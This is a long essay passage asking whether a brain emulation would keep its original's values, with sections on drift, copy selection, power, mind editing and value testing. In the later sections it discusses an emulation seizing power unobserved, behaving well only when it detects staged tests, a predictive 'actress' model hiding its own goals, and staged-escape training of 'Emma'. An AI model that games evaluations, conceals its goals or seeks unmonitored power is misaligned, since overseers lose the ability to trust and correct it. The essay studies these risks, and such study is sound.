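**Approval beforehand** would let Ruth list the changes she accepted, such as less anxiety. It respects the person taking the risk, but she would be approving a kind of life she had never experienced. The Dutch man was better placed, because he had lived both with and without stimulation. This standard can also make present mistakes permanent. A woman who is sure she never wants children might forbid a change that would make her a happy mother. And if the transfer created a new person, Ruth's list would impose her wishes on someone else. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* discusses a similar problem with advance directives. In its example, dementia turns a patient called Margo into a new person, "Margo 2", who may not share the earlier Margo's interests.

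An emulation giving **approval afterwards** would know what its new life was like, but the change might have caused the approval. The vampires may love their new lives only because they now have vampires' values, and Parfit's landowner may be glad he kept his estates. An emulation with a faulty dopamine system might regard recklessness as freedom. Almost any change would pass this test if it also made the emulation pleased with the result.

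Requiring approval under both sets of values would block these changes if Ruth had objected to them in advance. But it would also block some good changes, since a racist might refuse to give up a prejudice that he would be ashamed of once it was gone. It can also let harmful changes through. Suppose Ruth asks the engineers to remove her worry because it keeps her awake, and the emulation is delighted with the result. Both approve, but Ruth did not know how much of her care for Daniel began as worry, and the emulation no longer worries enough to notice what it has stopped doing for him.

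Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Wanting to find out may be reason enough for Ruth to take the risk herself, but a government about to give power to her emulation would need to know what the emulation would value. Critics of Paul reply that people can rely on the reports of others who have made the same choice. The first people to be emulated would have no such reports, and later ones would hear from emulations whose values might already have changed.

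Requiring both approvals seems the best default for an emulation with power over other people, because it usually preserves the original's values. It is least reliable when a change affects the feelings that would alert the emulation to a mistake. Operators should therefore be especially slow to reduce worry, remorse or concern for others, even if Ruth and her emulation both ask.

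## Would the values last once the emulation was running?

Even if the team got everything right and Ruth's emulation woke up with exactly her values, they could change later, because the emulation would keep learning in conditions no human has lived in. This section starts with how much people's values change in ordinary lives.

### How much adults' values change

Psychologists usually measure values by asking people how important various aims are to them. Many use Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten kinds of value, including security, power, benevolence (caring for people close to oneself) and universalism (caring for everyone and for nature). Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and questioned them seven times. The average correlation for a value was 0.53 between consecutive rounds,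 which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first round and the last.

These correlations show how well people kept their places relative to one another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed, and 0 would mean that the early answers did not help predict the later ones. Much of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is noise in the answers. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average correlation of only 0.75 after six weeks, when few people's values can really have changed. If the noise is about the same in every round, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 roughly cancels it out. The result, 0.83, is an estimate of true stability over ten years, since the rounds were two years apart on average.

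Some people's values changed much more than others'. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the values in 2008 and in 2020. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. The youngest generation changed most.

Correlations miss any change that everyone shares. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels that lasted 18 and 26 years, and found that all kinds of value changed until about age 40. As people got older, they cared more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. Ruth was old when she died, so her emulation's values might change more slowly than those of a young researcher's emulation. But this assumes that older people's values are steady because of what they have experienced, rather than because their brains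 are aging.

Personality traits follow a similar course. *Personality Stability and Change*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found that people's rankings relative to one another become more stable until early adulthood, with little further increase in stability after 25. Major life events usually have small effects. In *Life events and personality trait change*, Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025) examined ten events, including marriage, divorce, widowhood and unemployment, in panels totalling 196,256 people. The average change in a trait was 0.05 standard deviations. *Life events and personality change*, which combines 44 studies, also reports small effects, though they were larger for events in work than in love.

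A small average change in personality can hide large individual changes in opposite directions. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) found that the effects of life events depended on age, gender and how each person saw the event. For example, one widow may become more anxious and another more independent.

### Fifty years of experience in ten

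At five times human speed, Ruth's emulation would live through another 50 years while Daniel aged ten.

If the emulation's values kept changing at the Dutch rate, their correlation with its starting values would fall to about 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.39 after 50 years. Suppose Ruth valued security more than 98% of people do, or about two standard deviations above average. The best guess for her emulation would then be 0.39 × 2 = 0.78 standard deviations above average, or higher than about 78% of people. If scores follow a bell curve, there would be roughly a one in five chance that it valued security less than the average person.

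The few human studies that cover such long periods give broadly similar figures for personality. In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves at about 16 with how they described themselves 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.31 after correction for noise. Depending on the trait, 20% to 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error could easily explain. They were teenagers when the study began, so people first measured as adults would probably change less.

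In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) found almost no correlation between personality ratings made 63 years apart, but teachers made the first ratings and the participants rated themselves the second time. Harris and colleagues also cite two studies that began in adulthood. Correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.38 between Harvard graduates' traits at 22 and 67, and from 0.28 to 0.74 for middle-aged men retested after 30 years.

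The calculation for Ruth assumes that change keeps accumulating. If people instead tend to return to a personal set point, her emulation would stay closer to her than 0.39 suggests. Damian and colleagues found an average shift of half a standard deviation over 50 years, whereas people typically shift by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation in a single decade. Some of the change evidently accumulated, but the total was smaller than five separate decades of change would produce.

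Extrapolating from any of these people is risky. They aged alongside their friends, in bodies that gradually slowed down, and Ruth's emulation wouldn't. If it slowed to human speed for a one-hour visit from Daniel each week, about 35 days of its own time would pass between visits. Nobody has lived long enough to show what happens to a mind with 130 years of memories. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects emulated minds to become less flexible with experience, so that younger copies eventually replace them at work. Small errors in its update rules could also make an emulation change faster than any human would.

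Operators could avoid most of this drift by running 50 copies for one year each instead of one copy for 50 years. At the Dutch rate, each copy's values would still correlate at about 0.98 with Ruth's at the end of its year. The copies would not want to stop running, however, and the operators would have to decide what to do with them.

### Would the emulation approve of its own drift?

Wyeth expects an emulation to drift. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he points out that it would have to keep studying its original to continue understanding her goals. Otherwise it might come to care about her only a little, or perhaps even less.

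A commenter objected that his own values had changed over ten years, so a fast-running copy of him would soon diverge from him. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. Wyeth also feels protective toward the person he was 10 or 15 years ago, and finds it hard to imagine letting that person be killed.

One participant in the discussion was not persuaded by the reply, objecting that people judge past changes by their present values, which are bound to approve of themselves. He guessed that this circularity accounts for about 70% of the apparent endorsement and after-the-fact justification for another 20%. Only the last 10% would be real agreement, meaning that the earlier self would have approved too. He could imagine hundreds of years of drift producing a version of himself that he would find horrifying. Another participant answered that minds become much more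 stable after childhood. The panel studies support this, although they also show that adults keep changing.

The percentages are guesses, but the objection is good. It is less of a problem for Wyeth's claim that an emulation would care about its original. People often stay devoted to parents whose politics and religion they have given up. Ruth's emulation might come to disagree with her about most things and still refuse to let anyone hurt her.

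### Isolation and artificial surroundings

Other people help keep a person's values steady. Friends object when she says something callous and are hurt when she forgets to call. An emulation might go without such company for months of its own time, either because it ran too fast for others to keep up or because its operators kept it offline for security.

Prisoners held in isolation provide some of the closest human evidence. *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (1983) reports the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian's interviews with 14 men held alone in a Massachusetts prison. Some described violent fantasies and trouble controlling their impulses. The men were suing the prison, which may have affected what they reported, and the effects of being alone are hard to separate from those of being punished. Isolation is easier to prevent than most of the other conditions, since operators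 could run several emulations at the same speed. These should probably be emulations of different people, because copies of Ruth might all drift the same way without noticing.

Artificial surroundings could change values more subtly. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a model by Bardi and Goodwin in which cues in the environment can change values by an automatic or an effortful route. They can bring a value to mind without the person deciding to think about it, or lead the person to deliberately reconsider what is important. The operators of a simulated world would control nearly all of its cues. If a company filled that world with deadlines and performance rankings, the emulation might come to care more about achievement, even if nobody intended to change its values.

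Threats have shifted people's values within weeks. According to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, young Israelis gave more weight to security, tradition and power during the 2006 war with Lebanon, and less to benevolence and universalism. Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but soon went back to their earlier level. The Finns returned to normal life, whereas an emulation that operators could delete at any time might feel threatened for as long as it ran. Migration is a closer parallel than a brief crisis, because migrants also enter a new environment and often stay there. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists migration, serious illness and a military mission in Afghanistan among the events that have changed people's values.

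### Values that refer to oneself

Immanuel Kant joked about the harmony between King Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V, who wanted the same thing, namely Milan. An emulation and its original could be in harmony in the same way. Suppose again that Ruth survived her scan:

| What both of them think | What Ruth wants | What the emulation wants | Can both have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Children should be safe" | Safety for all children | The same | Yes |
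| "Daniel should be safe" | Safety for Daniel | The same | Yes |
| "My child should turn to me first" | Daniel turns to Ruth | Daniel turns to the emulation | No |
| "I should survive" | Ruth survives | The emulation survives | Not if there is only money to keep one of them alive |

The last two values contain the words "I", "my" or "me", which refer to whoever is thinking them. After perfect copying, the two Ruths therefore have the same character but different goals. A bank choosing between them would find them equally honest, but each might hire a lawyer to establish that she was Daniel's legal mother.

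Wyeth expects most people to have some values of this kind, because a mind has to think about itself to correct its own mistakes. He wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving math problems himself, and would not be satisfied if someone else solved them. His emulation would want the same for itself, but the two need not compete, since there are plenty of problems to solve. Serious conflict arises over things they cannot share, such as a marriage, a legal identity or limited computing time.

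Re-centering such values on the emulation, as Wyeth suggests, would not remove the conflict. If "I should survive" came to mean that the emulation should survive, the emulation would care about its own survival as much as Ruth cared about hers, and might compete with her. If the thought still referred to Ruth, the emulation would be loyal to her but have no concern for its own life, making it a very different character. The word "my" could cause trouble even after a destructive scan. An emulation that concluded it was not Ruth might also conclude that it had no child, and then have to decide what to do about its love for Daniel.

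How bad the conflict gets depends on the person. Wyeth says he cares about future versions of himself roughly equally, whatever they run on, and thinks this would be almost as true after he split in two. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked about people who want power for themselves rather than for a copy. Nobody has been copied, so people can only guess how they would feel.

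### Selection among copies

The values of a population of emulations could change even if no single emulation's values did. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy in which emulations do almost all the work. He expects most of them to be copies of a small number of very productive people, probably fewer than a thousand, and he expects competition among copies to push wages down to about the cost of running one. Employers would also make short-lived copies for single tasks, and for this work they would tend to copy people who minded less about ending or retiring afterward.

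Suppose there are 1,000 copies of Ruth, and 10 of them have drifted so far that they ignore Daniel and get 20% more work done. In each round, the operators replace all the copies with new ones, made from the existing copies in proportion to their output. After t rounds, the ratio of neglectful copies to devoted ones is

(10 / 990) × 1.2ᵗ.

The neglectful copies make up about half the population after 25 rounds and 99% after 50. At one round a month, 50 rounds would take about four years. Nobody would have chosen to remove Ruth's love for her son, and each devoted copy would have stayed devoted for as long as it existed.

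Operators could prevent this by making every new copy from the original scan, but that would discard the drifted versions along with whatever they had learned. Emulations of different people would still compete with each other. That competition might favor good qualities as well as bad ones, since customers who were free to choose would presumably prefer an honest emulation to a dishonest one.

### Power and unfamiliar situations

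People with little power have to care what others think of them. An emulation that ran a government or controlled thousands of copies of itself could ignore complaints that would have stopped Ruth. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015), volunteers decided how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. A laboratory game is very different from ruling a country, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a person who was honest in ordinary life would stay honest as a powerful emulation.

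Dai describes a broader worry in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. If people gained great power too quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might produce essentially random answers. They could also face temptations far stronger than any that exist now, or extremely persuasive but wrong arguments.

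Ruth wants what is best for Daniel, and for most of her life that meant things like paying for school and listening to him. Her emulation might have the power to erase his grief after a divorce, or to create a thousand simulated Daniels who were always happy. Ruth's feelings developed in a world where nobody could do either. Her emulation could have exactly her values and still choose badly, as Ruth might have in the same position.

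In his exchange with Wyeth, Dai said he was scared of what people might do with the resources of galaxies. Wyeth also feared extreme suffering, but hoped that good government of the emulations could prevent it. He was less concerned about wasting 10% or 20% of what the future could contain, partly because he did not believe there are "correct" values that an emulation could fail to find. Dai replied that the absence of correct values would make things worse, because it would then be unclear what even a simple aim such as not dying should mean for someone with copies.

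People have coped with a lot of novelty before. Human brains evolved in small bands of foragers, and most people now live decently in cities full of strangers. But they had many generations to develop laws and customs for city life. An emulation's speed could help it cope, since at five times human speed it would have five times as long to think about each decision in the outside world. The extra time would help most if the emulation's power grew slowly enough for it to learn from small mistakes.

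### Editing the mind

Psychologists can change adults' values a little with exercises that prompt people to re-examine them, but *Value incoherence precedes value change* notes that such changes can be short-lived and reversible. An edit to an emulation's synapses need not wear off, and the emulation might be able to make another the next day.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might accept, since he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. But each pill would make him slightly less opposed to taking the next. After 50 pills, only about 61% of his reluctance would remain (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), although he had agreed to every step. An emulation that reduced its worry slightly before each deadline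 could change in the same way.

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit to a limit, such as 95%, while he still cares enough to enforce it. Ruth's emulation could similarly agree on its first day that nobody, including itself, may edit certain feelings without outside permission. The agreement would not stop ordinary learning from weakening those feelings, and it would work only if the outsiders had the power to refuse.

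### Emma

The obvious way to prevent drift is to train the emulation until it reliably keeps the values its operators want. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates where this could lead with a story set in 2080, in which a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma starts as an average of their brains rather than a copy of one person, and needs the equivalent of several million years of adjustment before her thoughts are even as orderly as a dream.

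Once Emma can think clearly, OpenMind repeatedly tests whether she would act against humanity. It lets her believe that she has escaped, and stages betrayals and bereavements. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, engineers erase her memory, alter her brain and test her again. They attach fear to unwanted thoughts and give her an aversion to reflecting on her values. By the end, she has the values OpenMind wants, and they feel authentic to her.

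Bradley and Saad argue that this treatment would wrong Emma in at least ten ways. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, spies on and exploits her. It confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. Nobody could be sure what Emma felt during much of her training, because her brain would be in states "well outside the normal human range". OpenMind therefore couldn't reliably spare her pain by watching for brain states that indicate pain in humans.

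The training would also defeat the purpose of starting with a human. Emma cannot comfortably reflect on her values, so she cannot really endorse them. They might be very stable, but they would have come from OpenMind's training.

Ruth's emulation might need far less of this treatment, because an accurate copy would be coherent from the start and already have a decent person's values. Bradley and Saad do not claim Emma's case is typical. But operators who feared drift would still be tempted to monitor the emulation, confine it, stage tests and restore earlier versions. Those measures could lead to most of the ten wrongs.

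OpenMind could say that giving Emma a pleasant life makes up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that a later kindness does not cancel a wrong, and that happiness for one version of Emma does nothing for the versions OpenMind has deleted. The company could also argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse if it developed them first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned this way, they would help create the race they feared.

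Consent is a more promising defense for deceiving Ruth's emulation than for deceiving Emma. Emma could not agree in advance to the process that formed her mind, and OpenMind's constant deception would prevent her from giving informed consent later. Ruth could discuss the tests before her scan, and her emulation would remember the conversation. On the emulation's first day, operators could ask it whether it too accepted that some of its experiences would be staged, much as volunteers in a drug trial accept that they may get a placebo. They would have to let it refuse, and they could not use its consent to justify edits that later made it agree to anything.

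Doubts about whether emulations are conscious would not excuse harsh training. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would be enough to require a justification, because her training spans so many lifetimes. Harsh training would also be risky, because a mistreated emulation could have good reasons to turn against its operators. Training those reasons out of Ruth's emulation might weaken the sense of fairness that made Ruth worth copying.

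## How could anyone check that the values had survived?

The easiest check would be to ask the emulation whether it still cared about the same things. It would have Ruth's memories for comparison and might answer honestly, but its answer would be weak evidence because it would come from the mind being tested.

### Asking the emulation

An emulation whose values had changed could sincerely deny it, because it still had Ruth's picture of herself. Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, compared 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 10 with Alzheimer's and 11 healthy older people. Each participant described their own personality, and a close relative described the participant's current and earlier personality. The patients with frontotemporal dementia described themselves least accurately. When patients lacked insight, their descriptions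 best matched their personalities before the illness. An emulation would begin with the self-image Ruth had formed over eighty years, so if it had become less cautious, it might still call itself cautious until it had seen itself take a few risks. The study was small, and dementia may damage self-awareness in ways that a copying error would not.

The emulation could also make the opposite mistake and remember Ruth as more like its new self than she was. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked people what they believed, had them read a persuasive text, and then asked them to recall their initial beliefs. The participants' recollections leaned toward their current beliefs. *Learning from the past?* describes a similar effect in Germany, where vaccinated people overestimated how much they had trusted science early in the pandemic and unvaccinated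 people underestimated it.

Arguing well for a value doesn't prove that a person held it before. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two of them. When the participants read their answers aloud, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. Even among statements that people had given the most extreme rating, nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed.

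If the emulation noticed a change in its values, it would judge the change by its new standards. Its operators would learn little from a report that all was well, but a report of a problem would still be useful. If the emulation said it felt nothing on hearing Daniel's voice, they would have a strong reason to look for a fault.

### Testing the original before the scan

After a destructive scan, nobody could go back and ask Ruth a question they had forgotten. The team would have to test her several times beforehand and keep some of the results from the engineers, who might otherwise tune the model to match them. The emulation would also remember taking the tests, so it would need new versions of the questions. A reasonable program might combine five kinds of test:

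| Test | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questionnaires and moral dilemmas | Changes in stated principles and priorities | Principles the emulation states but does not act on |
| Choices with real stakes | Changes in how it weighs risk, money and harm to others | Its response to temptations too large to stage |
| Reports from people who know Ruth | Lost warmth, humor or attachment | Changes in parts of life they never saw |
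| Comparison of brain responses | A weak reaction to Daniel's voice behind the right words | Differences too fine or too rare for the recordings |
| Earlier trials in animals | Faults in the scanning method, chemistry or update rules | Endorsed values, which animals cannot describe |

Choices with real stakes test an emulation's values only if it cares about the stakes. It might have no use for money, but it could care about computing time or a payment to Daniel. Its choices could also reflect its situation rather than its values. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, conjectures that an agent that knows others can copy or reset it will, over time, show less caution and commitment than one that has to live with its mistakes. An accurate emulation of Ruth might therefore gamble in a test because it expected the operators to restore it afterward. Brunet proposes experiments that separately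 vary whether the agent believes it can be reset and whether its operators can actually reset it.

Relatives and friends may notice changes that questionnaires miss, as some relatives did after deep brain stimulation. But they are not very good at predicting a person's choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies in which relatives and other representatives guessed what medical treatment a patient would want. The representatives were right about 68% of the time, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, a rule based on what most Americans want was about as accurate as the representatives (78.5% against 78.4%). Relatives who recognise an emulation's laugh may therefore still not know what it would do with unfamiliar power.

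His judgment would be more useful in a personalized Turing test, in which he tried to pick Ruth's answer from pairs that each included one of the emulation's. Brunet would score such a test by the judge's distinguishing advantage:

advantage = |2 × (share of correct choices) − 1|.

Daniel's advantage would be 0 if he was right half the time and 0.5 if he was right three quarters of the time. A stranger might score 0 on the same pairs, so the result depends on the judge as well as the emulation. Brunet expects the easiest tests to pass to be short ones with strangers, and the hardest to be long contact with someone close, who knows how the person tends to change.

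To compare brain responses, researchers would record Ruth's brain activity while she listened to three voices, Daniel's, a friend's and a stranger's, and check whether the emulation's activity differed between them in the same way. This could detect a change like the one in the emulation described earlier, which sent Daniel money every month but was unmoved by his voice. However, brain scanners average over many neurons, and electrodes reach only a few places. A match would also be weaker evidence if the engineers had used the same recordings to build the emulation.

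Animal trials would test the emulation method, not Ruth's own emulation. Researchers could train mice to avoid a risky source of food, emulate some of them, and compare how the emulations and their living littermates learned when the risks changed. They could then simulate a dopamine drug in the emulations and give the real drug to the littermates. A mismatch might expose an error in the emulations' update rule before anyone scanned a person. Matching results would be encouraging evidence that emulation preserves learning and impulses, but they wouldn't show that it preserves a person's views about whether she ought to be cautious, because mice have no such views.

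### The limit set by human inconsistency

Ruth would sometimes have changed her moral judgments even without being emulated. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six different situations, and asked them again about a week later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. An emulation that reversed one in seven of Ruth's judgments on such dilemmas might therefore have changed no more than she would have in a week.

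Researchers often allow for this by dividing the emulation's agreement with the person by the person's agreement with herself. If Ruth repeats 80% of her earlier answers and the emulation matches 68% of them, its *normalized accuracy* is

68 / 80 = 85%.

A score of 85% does not mean that the emulation has 85% of her values. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would match half of her answers and score 62.5% (50/80). The score can also exceed 100%. Suppose Ruth gives her usual answer to each question 88.7% of the time, and her lapses are random. If asked twice, she will give the same answer about 80% of the time (0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80). A program that always gave her usual answer would match her 88.7% of the time and score about 111% (88.7/80), although it would be less like her than a copy that wavered as she does.

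Brunet argues that a clone should match the range of responses the person might have given, rather than one particular response. If Ruth never wavered about lying to Daniel but often changed her mind about whom a hospital should treat first, her emulation should do the same. Testing this would require asking the same questions many times, which is one reason to begin long before the scan.

Some inconsistency in a person's answers reflects a real change in their values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, repeating six of the comparisons in three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to settle on simpler rules as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear direction. If Ruth's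 answers had been moving steadily one way before the scan, the emulation should match her latest views rather than the average of her answers over time.

### A good average and a rare disaster

Suppose the team asks the emulation 500 questions, 5 of which offer it a chance to seize power without anyone finding out. It agrees with Ruth on 80% of the other 495, exactly as often as she agrees with herself, but gives the wrong answer to all 5. Its overall agreement is

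(0.8 × 495) / 500 = 79.2%,

for a normalized accuracy of 99%. Chance alone would typically move a score on 500 questions by about 1.8 percentage points, so the missing 0.8 would not stand out. The team should therefore decide in advance which failures would be unacceptable, and count those separately.

Even a perfect record on those tests leaves some risk. If the emulation fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the *rule of three*.

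After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. An emulation that made 1,000 comparable decisions a day might then fail about once a day. Testers would need 3 million trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to one in a million.

Operators could run thousands of trials only because they could restart the emulation from the same state each time, so that it never remembered the earlier ones. But trials of 3,000 versions of one temptation are not independent, since an emulation that resists one version will probably resist the rest. The results also apply only to situations like those in the tests. Operators would learn little from trials with small bribes about what the emulation would do with control of a government, or from trials on its first day about its values after fifty years of experience. If the emulation can tell that a situation is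 staged, the trials may measure only how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching.

The same rule applies to the scanning method. If thirty mouse emulations all succeeded, the method's failure rate could still be up to about 10% per mouse, however many times the team had tested each emulation. The first few human emulations would provide even less evidence about the next one.

### Language models that imitate individuals

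Researchers have already run into some of these problems with "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. A twin's makers also have to show that it resembles one person rather than people in general, even though it isn't a copy of anyone's brain.

The best-known early study is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to a social survey. The 2024 version reported a normalized accuracy of 85%, which is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. In a later revision with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, simulations given both the interviews and other survey answers matched 72.8% of people's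 responses. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later, so the normalized accuracy was 92%.

Much of that score required no knowledge of the individual. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question matched 59.3% of responses, for a normalized accuracy of 75%. Measured from that starting point, the twins covered about two thirds of the distance to the people's own consistency:

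(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%.

The twins were worse at predicting what participants did in games played for real money, such as one where they decided how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29. Twins built from only basic facts such as age and race had an error of 0.27, and predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. The interviews helped the model predict what people would say about politics, religion and family, but not how they would treat others when it cost them money.

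Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a broader test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy here measured how close the answers were, so a twin that chose 6 on a seven-point scale when the person chose 5 scored 0.833:

| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
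|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Even with all the data, the twins only weakly predicted which people would score higher than others. Their answers were closer to what the same model gave with no personal information than to the answers of the people they imitated. The twins' answers also tended to be more trusting and more accepting of hiring algorithms than those people's answers.

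Newer twins have done better in some respects. Those in the revised study by Park and colleagues agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions the models had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. Because these are the best results from 60 combinations of models and methods, and the questions differed from Peng's, they do not show how much of the improvement over Peng's results is real.

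Unusual people are still hard to model accurately. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older language models people's social media posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait, and their predictions for people at the extremes often stayed close to average. A twin of Ruth might be only moderately careful, and even that small error on the scale would matter a lot to anyone relying on her caution.

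An accurate scan would avoid much of this, because it would start with Ruth's own brain rather than a general-purpose model. But if engineers filled gaps in the scan with typical data from other brains, they could also pull her toward the average.

### Learning an emulation from behavior

Wyeth's plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* lies between a digital twin and a scanned emulation. He would train a program to predict a living person's actions from her circumstances and from recordings of her brain and body. At first the recordings would be recent enough to make prediction easy. Engineers would then supply older and older ones, so that the program had to work out what she would choose instead of reading from the recordings a choice she had already made.

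This plan has a large advantage for testing because Ruth would still be alive. The team could put any new question to both her and the program, and repeat the comparison every year to see whether their answers were diverging.

The main danger is that a program could predict Ruth without sharing her values. Wyeth discusses a warning from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such a program to an alien actress who must be smarter than the person she plays. Running a model of Ruth's brain once would produce one thing she might say. A program might have to run the model many times, or find a shortcut, to calculate that she had a 30% chance of saying it. Training that rewards accurate probabilities could therefore produce a program that is more capable than Ruth and has its own goals. It could give all her answers about Daniel while caring only about predicting them correctly,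 or about something nobody had thought to test.

Wyeth replies that the problem shrinks as the data improve. If the recordings made Ruth's next action almost certain, predicting her would be no harder than simulating her, and training might favor a plain simulation over an actress. He also advises engineers to start from scratch rather than adapt a large existing model, so that the program would probably not begin much smarter than the person. Peng and colleagues' results also support this advice, because their twins kept much of the underlying model's outlook. But one person's life might not provide enough data to train a program from scratch.

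Wyeth considers Ruth's surroundings the biggest obstacle to his plan. If her next remark depends on what Daniel is about to say, the program must learn to predict Daniel as well, and eventually much of the world around them. Wyeth would therefore train it in an environment built to supply everything relevant outside her, though he isn't sure how hard this would be. He also suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is unsafe by default, although Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that imitation learning probably would not threaten humanity's survival.

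Behavioral tests are least informative about a program trained to pass them. If an emulation were built from an accurate scan, engineers would have a reason besides the tests to expect it to choose as Ruth would in new situations, because it would produce choices in the same way her brain did. A learned emulation would give them that reason only if its internal workings also matched hers. Today's recordings of human brains are too sparse to establish such a match, so a learned emulation could behave like Ruth in every test and its operators still would not know what it would do with power she had never had.
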